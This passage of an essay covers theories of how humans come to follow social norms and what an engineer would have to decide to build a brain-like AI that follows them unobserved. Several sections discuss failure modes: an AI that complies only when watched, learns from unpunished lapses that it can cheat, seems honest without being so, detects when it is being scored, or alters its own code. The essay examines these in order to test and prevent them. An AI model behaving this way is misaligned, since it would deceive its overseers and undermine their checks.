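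1. **Detection.** Brainstem circuits respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact. They switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
2. **Prediction.** Neurons in the amygdala and nearby areas receive input from the cortex and learn to predict Steering Subsystem signals. After enough practice, the mere thought of Rita can switch on the "person" signal when she isn't there.
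3. **Attention.** A detector that fires also draws attention to whatever set it off. The predictors then learn from thoughts about Rita, and not from whatever you were daydreaming about when she walked in.
4. **Reading feelings.** Another predictor has learned which patterns in your cortex accompany your own distress. When you notice Rita, the "person" signal briefly turns your attention away from your own body. Any idea of distress in your cortex at that moment probably concerns her, so the Steering Subsystem can treat the predictor's output as a sign that she is upset.
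5. **Reward.** The Steering Subsystem turns that sign into a reward or a punishment.

Step 4 works only if the brain controls when the predictor learns. A simple learning rule shows why:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (actual signal − old prediction).

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the signal is 1 when you are distressed. Over three episodes of your own distress, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. When Rita is upset and you aren't, the predictor fires but the actual signal is 0. If learning continued, three such encounters would reduce the prediction to about 0.11, and you would learn to ignore her distress. Byrnes therefore proposes that the learning rate falls to zero whenever you aren't attending to your own body.

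For step 5, a rough version of his idea is

reward = importance of the encounter × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure.

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and displeasure counts as negative pleasure. A friend's distress is therefore unpleasant and an enemy's is enjoyable. People can become friends partly because good things happen when they are around, such as them feeding you when you're hungry, so no gene has to describe what a friend is.

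### How this could produce norm-following

The detectors fire most strongly when somebody looks at you or speaks to you, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. The circuit that makes you want friends to be happy therefore also makes you want them to be happy with *you*. *Social drives 1* (2025) calls the reward from a friend's pleasure in general "Sympathy Reward" and the reward from a friend being pleased with you "Approval Reward". It adds two corresponding rewards for the displeasure of enemies.

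*Social drives 2* (2025) derives norm-following from Approval Reward. Someone whose friends admire honesty will find it rewarding to be honest, or even to imagine those friends noticing. This also explains why 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds, because they care much more about what the 17-year-olds think.

Enforcement is harder to explain. A reader of the essay pointed out that punishing a liar shows that you value honesty only if people already know that those who value honesty punish liars. If nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody could expect approval for it, so nobody would start. In reply, Byrnes suggested that people first get angry for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. For example, if Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents can order only one, Alice may get angry at Beth for making her evening worse.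 After seeing many such quarrels, everyone learns that people get angry at those whose behavior they dislike. Carol can then impress Doris, whom she admires, by getting angry at someone who does something Doris dislikes, even something as minor as wearing the wrong jeans.

If Byrnes is right, a child who corrects Max has inherited a desire for approval but has learned the rule and what enforcing it shows about her. None of these is an inherited mechanism for norms. Byrnes is therefore closer to Heyes, who also thinks humans inherit a heightened taste for social reward, than to Sripada and Stich. A girl who had never seen anyone mind a broken rule would have had little chance to learn what such anger means, so she should rarely correct Max unless he spoils a game she was enjoying.

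Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about the reading of feelings, and openly speculative about the circuits for particular social instincts. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons supposed to mark people as friends or enemies. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The essay also describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that makes the theory's first steps more plausible. The model starts with a simple detector for one object making another move, uses it to learn what hands look like, and then uses hands to learn where people are looking.

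### Does the brain divide this way?

The best anatomical evidence comes from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by their active genes. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring regions have the most kinds of neuron. The number of types rises more slowly than the number of neurons in the learning regions, and faster in the steering regions.

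One argument is that a learning algorithm can grow by repeating the same parts, whereas each reflex needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of head muscles to contract in the right order without letting food into the airway. In rodents, researchers have produced thirst, itch, nausea and the experience of social isolation by stimulating particular groups of brain cells.

This fits Byrnes's division well, but it is weak evidence about whether the cortex starts out without useful content. A count of cell types could be the same for a network with random connections and one whose connections already do something useful.

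As evidence from newborns, Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and only gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. Spelke, who proposes systems of core knowledge, and other psychologists who think humans start with built-in knowledge take the other side. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to reject his view too.

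Byrnes asks three things about any ability that a young infant seems to have:

- **Is it real?** Newborns supposedly imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but they also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.
- **Did the infant learn it?** A three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds, and learning may begin in the womb.
- **Which part of the brain produces it?** An unlearned ability is no problem for Byrnes if it comes from the brainstem.

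These questions are sensible, but they make his hypothesis hard to refute, because he can usually reply that the infant learned quickly or that the brainstem was responsible. A clear counterexample would be an ability that is useful, unlearned and dependent on the Learning Subsystem. The chicks raised in round cages still used the shape of an enclosure to find their bearings. That ability might qualify if researchers could show that it was unlearned and depended on the parts of a bird's brain that correspond to the cortex or hippocampus.

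Orderly structure in a young cortex doesn't by itself refute Byrnes's view. The monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues raised without seeing faces had a normal layout of the visual field across their brains, but Byrnes could count that as large-scale wiring. Some early order may also come from training before birth, since waves of activity in the retina sort connections before an animal has seen anything.

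Byrnes also argues from granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and he finds it hard to believe that less than a gigabyte of DNA specifies each connection. In fruit flies, the corresponding connections differ even between genetically identical individuals. If the mixing is random in its details, the neurons that receive the mixed signals must learn what the signals mean before they can use them. This is a good argument about the cerebellum but a weaker one about the cortex, because not every cortical area has granule cells.

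### Can genes reach a learned concept?

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner takes the symbol-grounding problem further and argues that genes can't directly specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, cheating on a partner or someone of higher status. Genes can specify a circuit that responds to a cute face, because the nerve cells carrying signals from the eye are in predictable places, but a learned concept such as death probably has no predictable place in the brain. An engineer who wanted an AI to value trees would have the same difficulty, since nobody can predict before training where in the network its concept of a tree will be.

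Turner argues that the concept of a person need not end up in the same place in every brain, because people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit that depended on the concept being in its usual place would not work in them, yet they care about other people too. Turner is replying to the suggestion that similar brains and similar experiences may put the concept in roughly the same place in everyone.

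This is a strong objection to the idea that genes specify fixed locations for learned concepts, but not to predictors, which can learn to respond to a concept wherever it forms. A reviewer of Turner's essay similarly argued that the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from the body, so the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon becomes linked to fear without genes having to specify where that thought is represented. Turner replied that he knew of no evidence to justify confidence that this works for abstract concepts.

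Turner put the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. That criticism is weak support for the last change. Lehrman cited research by the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo that traced a chick's pecking back to its movements in the egg, which is a reason to study how behaviour develops but is little evidence of how much genes can specify.

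Turner's argument creates a problem for the instinct account. If the cortex learns from scratch, an inherited motive to punish rule-breakers needs some signal that the brainstem can produce without understanding rules. Angry faces, raised voices and surprise are possible signals, but all three also occur when nobody has broken a rule. Sripada and Stich could instead suppose that part of the cortex has an inherited learning algorithm specialised for norms, which Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch allows.

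### How much wiring can a genome specify?

The cortex need not start out random just because the genome is too small to list all its connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that such a list would take at least 10¹⁵ bits for the human cortex, about a million times the roughly 10⁹ bits in the genome. But a short rule can specify a large network. For example, "connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours" works for any number of neurons.

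To see whether short rules could also produce useful networks, the researchers trained a small "genomic" network to generate the connections of a larger one. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strong the connection between them should be. The researchers trained the large network on a task for a few steps, trained the small network to approximate the resulting connections, restarted the large network from that approximation, and repeated the cycle. They then tested large networks with connections generated by the small one, without training them further.

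| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy in each case. When the researchers shuffled the connections of a digit network, its accuracy fell to that level, so the small network must have passed on a specific pattern of wiring. By Byrnes's definition, the unshuffled networks do not learn from scratch. The small size of the genome therefore doesn't show that the cortex learns from scratch. Compressing the wiring of the whole cortex a million-fold would be much harder, but evolution would need to specify initial wiring only where it was worth having.

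Networks that inherited compressed wiring for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started at random, as if they first had to unlearn the digits. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred wiring from photographs to house numbers, compressed wiring for the first two layers gave better results than copying those layers from a trained network, but compressed wiring for the last two layers was worse than a random start. Early layers tend to detect general features such as edges, while the last layers are more specific to the task. If brains are similar, inherited wiring would be more useful for seeing faces than for knowing customs that differ from place to place, such as how to dress for a funeral.

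These results also limit Turner's argument. The digits stayed the same throughout, so the "genome" could specify which unit should respond to a seven. Real genes might do the same for something every generation encounters, such as a face, but not for Rita.

A later experiment suggests that repetition makes compression easier. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from copies of one module. The networks had to remember up to 40 binary digits and report, for example, whether the number of ones was odd or even. With 80 neurons in each module, training every connection between successive modules directly means adjusting 243,200 values (38 × 80²). A small generator network produced these connections instead, and its number of adjustable values barely grew as the task got longer. In networks with smaller modules,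 the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better. But the connections that read out the answers still had to be trained, so the result is closer to the inherited large-scale wiring that Byrnes allows than to a finished innate ability.

### Is this the old distinction again?

Byrnes's division avoids the most serious problem with "innate or learned?" because it sorts parts of the brain rather than whole behaviours. On his account, a child's norm-following depends on a brainstem circuit that makes approval rewarding, a cortex that has learned the rule, and predictors that connect the two, so it makes no sense to ask which subsystem the behaviour belongs to. The 90 percent figure refers only to brain volume and doesn't mean that learning is responsible for 90 percent of what people do.

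The division also depends only on whether a part can do anything useful before it learns. Even if it can, its effects aren't necessarily fixed or universal. Chen and Macosko reject the comparison with nature and nurture for a similar reason. The learning regions depend on genetically specified algorithms, while puberty, body fat and social dominance can change the strength of drives in the steering regions.

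Other criticisms still apply. *Two subsystems* compares the genome to the brain's source code, with instincts written into it as specific instructions. Developmental systems theorists reject this picture. Byrnes needs built-in detectors for one's own species, and a duckling's response to its mother's call is of this kind, but Gottlieb found that it didn't develop normally in ducklings that had heard neither themselves nor their siblings. Byrnes also thinks the human brainstem draws a newborn's attention to faces, but the monkeys that grew up without seeing faces later looked at hands instead. If monkeys have a built-in face detector, it must be weak or fade without use. Calling a circuit "genetically specified" doesn't explain what else it needs to develop.

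It is also unclear when a part of the brain "starts". Byrnes often refers to birth, but the cortex may have been learning for weeks by then, and some areas mature much later. An area that does nothing useful at birth but works at five months might have learned or simply finished growing. A claim that it learned from scratch therefore has to specify the age and the experience, just as a claim about robustness does.

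The definition of learning from scratch allows more inherited structure than the comparison with random weights suggests. A meta-learned network starts with weights that are far from random, but it may still do no better than chance on a new task until it sees the first example. Evolution could have tuned the cortex for norms in the same way, and a newborn's cortex would still produce nothing useful. The cortex could therefore learn from scratch and still have a strong inherited bias towards norms, so proving that it learns from scratch wouldn't settle the dispute between the instinct and gadget accounts.

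An artificial system's starting state is much easier to determine than a person's, because engineers can read the initial weights and the code that computes the reward. They could make the division between built-in and learned parts exact, even if it is only approximate in people. But they would still face the symbol-grounding problem, because they would have to write the reward code before the AI had learned what a friend is.

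## What must the engineer decide instead?

Imagine an engineer who wants a brain-like AGI to share a workshop with people. The workshop has a rule that everybody cleans a tool before putting it back. She gives the AI this specification: it complies with a shared rule when unobserved, and objects when others break it. Deciding that norm-following should be "innate" or "learned" wouldn't tell her what to build. She has to make eight narrower decisions:

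- what architecture and weights the AI starts with
- what rules it learns by
- what draws its attention
- what rewards it, and what triggers those rewards
- who brings it up, and what they teach it
- when it learns each thing, and in what order
- which parts can still change after training
- over what range of conditions the behaviour must hold

She also has to make the specification more precise. "Unobserved" might mean that nobody is in the room, or that nobody could ever find out who left the chisel dirty. An AI that cleans its tools at night only because someone inspects them in the morning would meet the first definition but not the second. She needs a standard for objecting too, since an AI that complained about everybody would catch every offender. As with the children who met Max, the useful measure is how much more often it objects when somebody has broken the rule than when nobody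 has.

### What it starts with and how it learns

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose an AI with three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls when the other two learn and from what. Dupoux and his colleagues point out that no animal starts life with a randomly connected brain. Byrnes, who thinks the human cortex learns from scratch, rejects the idea that evolution "pretrained" it. The engineer can choose where her system starts without knowing who is right about brains. She could use random weights, weights tuned by simulated evolution, or a language model already trained on text about workshops.

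The engineer can also choose whether to build in a component for norms. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built one into the simulated agents described in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Each agent has a classifier that learns to predict whether the group would approve of what another agent is doing. Each agent also has a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of, which it does by zapping the offender with a beam.

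Agents in this world change colour according to their recent behaviour, so others can recognise an offender without having seen the offence. Groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding and earned more per agent. The norms began as chance patterns and grew because agents joined in punishing whatever others punished. A group could therefore settle on a worse norm than another it might have had. The designers did not write the rules, but they built a place to store them and a motive to enforce them, which is close to Sripada and Stich's model of the human mind.

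The learning rule affects the two halves of the specification differently. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer rules by watching experienced agents, and newcomers can learn the rules quickly enough to sustain them as the population changes. According to the paper, it may often be more efficient to learn a habit that complies with a norm than to plan each action around it. A habit of wiping chisels would work at night as well as by day. But it would give the AI no reason to object when somebody else puts one back dirty, unless the AI also disliked surprises, as Heyes thinks small children do.

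### What it notices

Dupoux and colleagues would give System M built-in detectors for signals such as faces, direct gaze and displays of dominance. Many of these detectors are easy to build. They say an infant's preference for faces can be reduced to a preference for a dark T-shape on a white background. A detector for annoyed voices would help the AI learn the workshop's rules and many other things.

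People are more selective than this about whom they watch. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, had people play a game in which a barrier could block the way to a treasure chest. To pass it, they needed an amulet, which only one of several wizards held. At each step, a player could move or watch another character move, and most of the other characters knew which wizard to visit. The researchers compared the players with a model that infers a character's goal and then weighs the value of watching against the delay. The model closely predicted what people did in all four experiments. A version that inferred goals but ignored the delay watched for too long.

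An engineer could copy this skill, but it might not help an AI learn norms. The players watched others to reach their own goal, whereas cleaning a chisel for the next person does nothing for one's own goals. An AI that watched people only when it needed something from them could miss the rule about cleaning the chisel.

Vinitsky and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every agent a record of every punishment, including those it didn't see. The record counts each missed chance to punish as approval. That would be risky in a real workshop, where people often say nothing because they are busy or shy.

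### What it finds rewarding

*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes's account of his revisions to the series, points out that a brain-like AGI will have a slot in its code for a reward function, and that programmers can put anything in it. But they can't leave it empty and expect a good result. If the game-playing program MuZero received a reward of zero for everything, it would make random moves forever.

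Suppose that cleaning a tool costs the AI 1 unit of reward and that somebody's disapproval costs it 10. Let p be the chance that somebody notices a dirty tool and disapproves, and let v be a cost that the AI pays for breaking a rule whether or not anybody notices. The AI does better by cleaning if

10p + v > 1.

If v is zero, it should clean only when the chance of disapproval is above 10 percent. If that chance falls to 1 percent at night, v has to be more than 0.9 for it to clean. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* separates these two motives in a similar way. An agent learns from punishment that a norm exists and also gets a reason to comply, but designers can often supply that reason by making a machine that wants to comply.

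The difficulty is deciding what should trigger v, which is the symbol-grounding problem again. One solution is a classifier like Vinitsky's, which learns from the group's reactions what counts as an offence. Another is to copy the predictors in Byrnes's account of the brain. After enough real disapproval, the thought of leaving a chisel dirty would make the AI expect disapproval, and that expectation would feel bad even with no one else present.

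But the expectation can fade. Suppose the AI can tell when it is alone, starts by expecting the full 10 units of disapproval, and corrects its prediction by a tenth of the error each time it leaves a tool dirty at night and nothing happens. After n such nights it expects

10 × 0.9ⁿ.

This falls below 1, the cost of cleaning, after 22 nights. An AI that never misbehaved would never learn that it could get away with it, so its good behaviour would depend partly on not having experimented.

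The engineer could prevent the fading by freezing the predictor. Something similar may happen in goslings, which learn what their mother looks like between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that a predictor in the gosling's brain learns her appearance during those hours and then permanently stops updating. A frozen predictor would keep the AI cleaning chisels at night, but the AI would also go on cleaning them, and scolding people about them, after the workshop had dropped the rule.

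### Who brings it up, and when

If an AI is to learn from disapproval, somebody has to supply it. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this is one way norms pass from person to person. If so, the engineer must also decide who the AI's companions are.

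The choice of rules also matters. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) simulated agents that foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so agents had trouble learning which berries had harmed them. They did better when eating the poisonous kind was taboo and other agents punished it. With a second taboo, on a harmless berry, they learned to enforce and obey taboos faster and more reliably, presumably because they got more practice. The engineer might therefore add a pointless rule to her workshop, such as hanging every hammer with its head to the left.

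Raising an AI in a loving human family, which is many people's first idea, can bring out kindness only if the AI is already built to respond to a family. In *Two paths forward*, a chapter of his series that he revised in 2026, Byrnes writes that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with gruesome results, and that it wouldn't work at all with a rock. He thinks it would probably work for an AI with human-like social instincts, but he doubts that it is practical.

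His reason is speed. Computer chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons, so he thinks a brain-like AGI might run 1,000 times faster than a person even if it used the chips very inefficiently. It could then get 20 years of experience in about a week. But 5,000 hours of conversation with a human would still take 208 days, because the human can't speed up. Having ten copies talk to ten people and then merging what they learned would cut this to about three weeks, but a company in a hurry would still be tempted to skip the conversations.

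Byrnes hopes the AI could learn mostly by watching sped-up videos, perhaps with labels that show which people to admire. He notes that deliberate teaching is rare in most cultures and that children learn a lot by watching. Heyes gives conversation a larger role, and an AI can't converse with a video. If she is right, an AI trained on videos might learn what people do in workshops but reason poorly about what they ought to do.

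The order of lessons also matters. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then reward it for responses that people like, while children observe, act and get feedback all at once. The engineer might want the AI to learn to clean tools before it can tell whether anyone is watching, so that its motive doesn't depend on being watched. Byrnes doubts that good motives will naturally form first. People react to how an AI comes across, so it may learn to seem honest more easily than it learns to be honest.

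### What can change later, and how far the behaviour must reach

Dupoux and colleagues would let Systems A and B keep learning throughout the AI's life but hold System M fixed. Byrnes expects continued learning to wear away much of the effect of an upbringing. Parents often shape how a child behaves at home, but then the child grows up, moves to a distant city and finds that other habits suit her better. Byrnes thinks an AGI would likewise settle into whatever suited its rewards and surroundings. But he adds that it might take irreversible steps early on, including changes to its own code, that could lock in what it learned in its "childhood".

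The engineer therefore has to decide what may change in each part. She probably wants the stored rules to change when the workshop changes them. She may want the reward code to stay the same. The predictors are harder because they need to learn new offences without learning that offences at night carry no penalty.

Last, she has to decide in which situations the behaviour must hold. The AI might be alone for one night or for a year. It might move to a workshop with different rules, find that everybody else has stopped cleaning, or gain control of the security cameras. Success in one of these situations is little evidence of success in another.

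### Where the two accounts lead to different designs

If the engineer wants to copy the way humans come to follow norms, her design depends on which account of humans is true.

| Decision | If the instinct account is right | If the gadget account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | a component that finds and stores rules | no component for norms |
| Learning rules | perhaps a special one for norms | the same ones for everything |
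| Attention | signs that somebody has broken a rule | faces, voices and anger in general |
| Reward | breaking a rule feels bad, and enforcing it feels good | approval feels good, and surprises feel bad |
| Upbringing | enough contact with a group to pick up its rules | people who correct, explain and discuss rules |
| Order and timing | the component is ready before the AI meets any rules | mindreading and conversation come before reasoning about rules |
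| After training | rules change, but the motive to enforce them stays | the motive can change too, so people have to maintain it |
| Range | the AI objects even if it has never seen anyone object | the AI may object only if it grew up among people who did |

On the instinct account, copying human rewards is enough only if the copy includes the detector for broken rules and the motive to enforce them. If the engineer leaves these out, even a good upbringing may not replace them. On the gadget account, she could copy human rewards perfectly and still get an AI that never objects to a broken rule, because the specialised part is learned from other people. An AI with the rewards that Byrnes describes in *Social drives 2* would likewise need to see some ordinary quarrels.

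Some decisions are the same on both accounts. The AI has to get the content of the rules from its surroundings, and it needs some way to tell approval from disapproval. The engineer has to decide what stays fixed after training, and she has to test the AI when it believes it is alone.

The engineer also doesn't have to copy humans. Even if every child learns to enforce rules from other people, an engineer can build in the motive to enforce them, as Vinitsky and colleagues did. Psychologists disagree about what made humans follow norms, but there may be other ways to build a system that follows them.

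### Why an AI may not turn out like a child

Most children grow up to follow norms, even though their families and cultures are very different. An AI with the same rewards as a child could still turn out differently, because all of those childhoods share features that the AI's training might lack.

One decision is how fast the AI runs relative to the people it learns from. If somebody frowns two seconds after a child puts back a dirty chisel, the child can easily connect the two. For an AI that runs 1,000 times faster, the same delay is equivalent to 33 minutes, and it will have done many other things by then. Köster's agents had the same trouble connecting a slow poison to its effects.

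Copying also changes what an AI can learn. Suppose the AI slips on one night in 100. A single AI would take about six years to make the 22 slips it needs to learn that there is no point in cleaning when alone. A thousand copies would slip ten times a night between them. If they merged what they had learned every morning, all of them would stop cleaning after three nights. Human children can't pool their experience like this, which may be one reason their habits last.

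A small child also depends on the people who approve or disapprove of her. They bring food, comfort and company, so their approval predicts nearly everything she wants. An AI gets electricity whether or not people approve of it, and approval will matter to it only as much as its designers and training make it matter.

The child can't escape punishment either, and for years she is weaker than the people who punish her. An AI might become much more powerful than the people around it. Byrnes has gone back and forth over whether people driven by approval behave well only because there is always some chance of getting caught. He tentatively thinks that pride in being honest or helpful can survive even a great imbalance of power, but only if the AI is set up in the right way, which nobody yet knows how to do.

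### Tests that vary the childhood

Engineers can vary each of these conditions separately, which psychologists can't do with children.

| Condition | Test | Result that would count against the design |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | let the AI work with people present, with nobody there for a night, and with nobody there for months | it cleans less the longer it is alone |
| Speed | train it at human speed and at 1,000 times human speed | only the slow version connects disapproval with its cause |
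| Copying | merge the learning of many copies, or keep them separate | the merged copies stop cleaning sooner |
| Dependence | let its teachers control its access to computing power, then take that control away | it stops caring what they think |
| Punishment | raise some AIs among people who correct one another, and others among people who never do | the second group rarely objects, though the design was supposed to include a motive to enforce rules |

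Nobody could ethically run the test for punishment on children. Running it on an artificial system would show whether that particular design needs correction from others, but not whether children do. This may also raise ethical problems, since Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would be conscious, and Dupoux and colleagues consider the moral status of such systems an open question.

The effect of observation is hard to test because somebody eventually has to look at the tools. A clever AI may realise this, so the engineer has to vary what the AI believes about being watched and check that it holds the intended belief.

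Rare failures also take a long time to find. To be 95 percent confident that the AI leaves a tool dirty on fewer than one night in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 nights without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Even then, the result applies only to nights like the ones she tested.

### The same behaviour from different designs

Very different designs can behave like a person on an ordinary day, so checking for that would be much quicker but wouldn't tell them apart. The table shows how three simple designs might behave.

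| What drives the AI | An ordinary day | A year of nights alone | Everybody else stops cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual approval from others | cleans | stops | stops |
| A built-in cost for breaking a stored rule | cleans | cleans | cleans until it learns that the rule has gone |
| Imitation of what people usually do | cleans | cleans | stops |

Anybody who watched the three only on the ordinary day would see no difference between them. Even if a child behaved the same way that day, it wouldn't follow that any of the three had a child's learning biases. Repeating a famous experiment wouldn't show this either, because an AI that corrected Max the puppet might have a motive to enforce rules, or it might have read about the experiment.

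### What language models already have

Today's strongest AI systems are built around language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about what people may and may not do. This gives the engineer a large part of what both accounts say a child has to learn. Such a model can classify a dirty chisel as an offence from a description of the workshop, so she could use its output to trigger the cost v instead of training a classifier from scratch. Text probably covers norms that people enforce with a glance or a tone of voice less completely, because people don't write most of those moments down.

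Knowing a rule is different from being motivated to follow it. Language models need instruction tuning before they reliably do what people ask. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes accepts that language models now mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way. If you ask one to fix a program's memory leaks, it usually won't delete the program to do it.

Byrnes credits imitation for the good behaviour of language models. A person who watches her colleagues clean their tools learns how they do it, then decides whether to do the same. A model trained to predict what people write reproduces what it has observed without needing a separate reason to. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would be more like the person, so the good behaviour of language models is no evidence that it would behave well.

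Developers also train language models with rewards, and the engineer's questions about rewards apply more to a model when more of its behaviour comes from them. Byrnes's argument rests on how the two kinds of system learn, and an engineer could test it by assigning both to the night shift.

Another limitation, according to Dupoux and colleagues, is that people choose a language model's training data beforehand, so unlike children, the model doesn't learn for itself whom to trust. Once deployed, it also learns almost nothing more on its own. A new employee in the workshop would find out within a week which written rules nobody follows and whose complaints to take seriously, but the model might have to be told these things again every morning.

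### How much of human nature to copy

*Two paths forward* describes two ways to build a brain-like AGI that people could trust. Engineers who want a "controlled AGI" decide what it should be trying to do, such as designing a better solar cell without harmful side effects, and then try to give it exactly that goal. Engineers who want a "social-instinct AGI" copy the drives behind human kindness and conscience, then let the AGI's goals develop from them. They would trust the result because they understood the process that produced it, even if they couldn't list the AGI's goals.

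Byrnes wants researchers to work on both approaches, and he thinks an AGI could combine them. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, because humans show that such drives can produce decent behaviour, while there is no natural example of a controlled AGI.

He wouldn't copy everything. He thinks separate circuits produce compassion and the enjoyment of other people's suffering, so engineers could strengthen the first and weaken or remove the second, though he expects side effects. Choosing what to leave out could be awkward, since anger plays a part in his own account of how people come to enforce rules. An AI without anger might be pleasant to work with but fail to object when someone breaks a rule.

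Byrnes also admits that the comparison with humans gives no guarantee. If an AGI were like a human in every respect, engineers could predict its behaviour from ours. But it will have a different childhood, an incomplete copy of our drives, and perhaps ten times as many neurons. Engineers would therefore need to understand in detail how drives and experience combine to produce a conscience, and he says no textbook explains this yet.

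Dupoux and colleagues propose copying the process that produced human nature instead of its results. A set of numbers, acting as a genome, specifies an AI's starting state. The AI then learns over a whole simulated life, and a fitness function scores that life. A search program changes the numbers to raise the score and starts again. People write only the fitness function and the environments, and the search finds everything else, including the detectors and the schedule of learning. This would take an enormous amount of computing, because each life is one data point and the search might need millions.

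This approach would let an engineer avoid choosing between the instinct and gadget accounts. The search could produce a built-in motive to enforce rules if that raised the score, but might not if AIs learned to enforce rules quickly enough from one another. She would still have to write the specification into the fitness function. She would have one advantage over evolution, which could select for good behaviour in private only through its consequences. She could score an AI on the complete record of its simulated life, including times when it had every reason to think it was alone.

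Dupoux and colleagues warn that the AIs might pursue the internal signals that had raised their scores, much as people can become addicted to things that feel good but harm them. They also expect that the more freely an AI learns, the harder it will be to keep it to its intended goals, and they suggest that people should be able to inspect and restrict System M. In the workshop, that would mean checking whether the AI had evolved a dislike of dirty tools or just the ability to tell when it was being scored.
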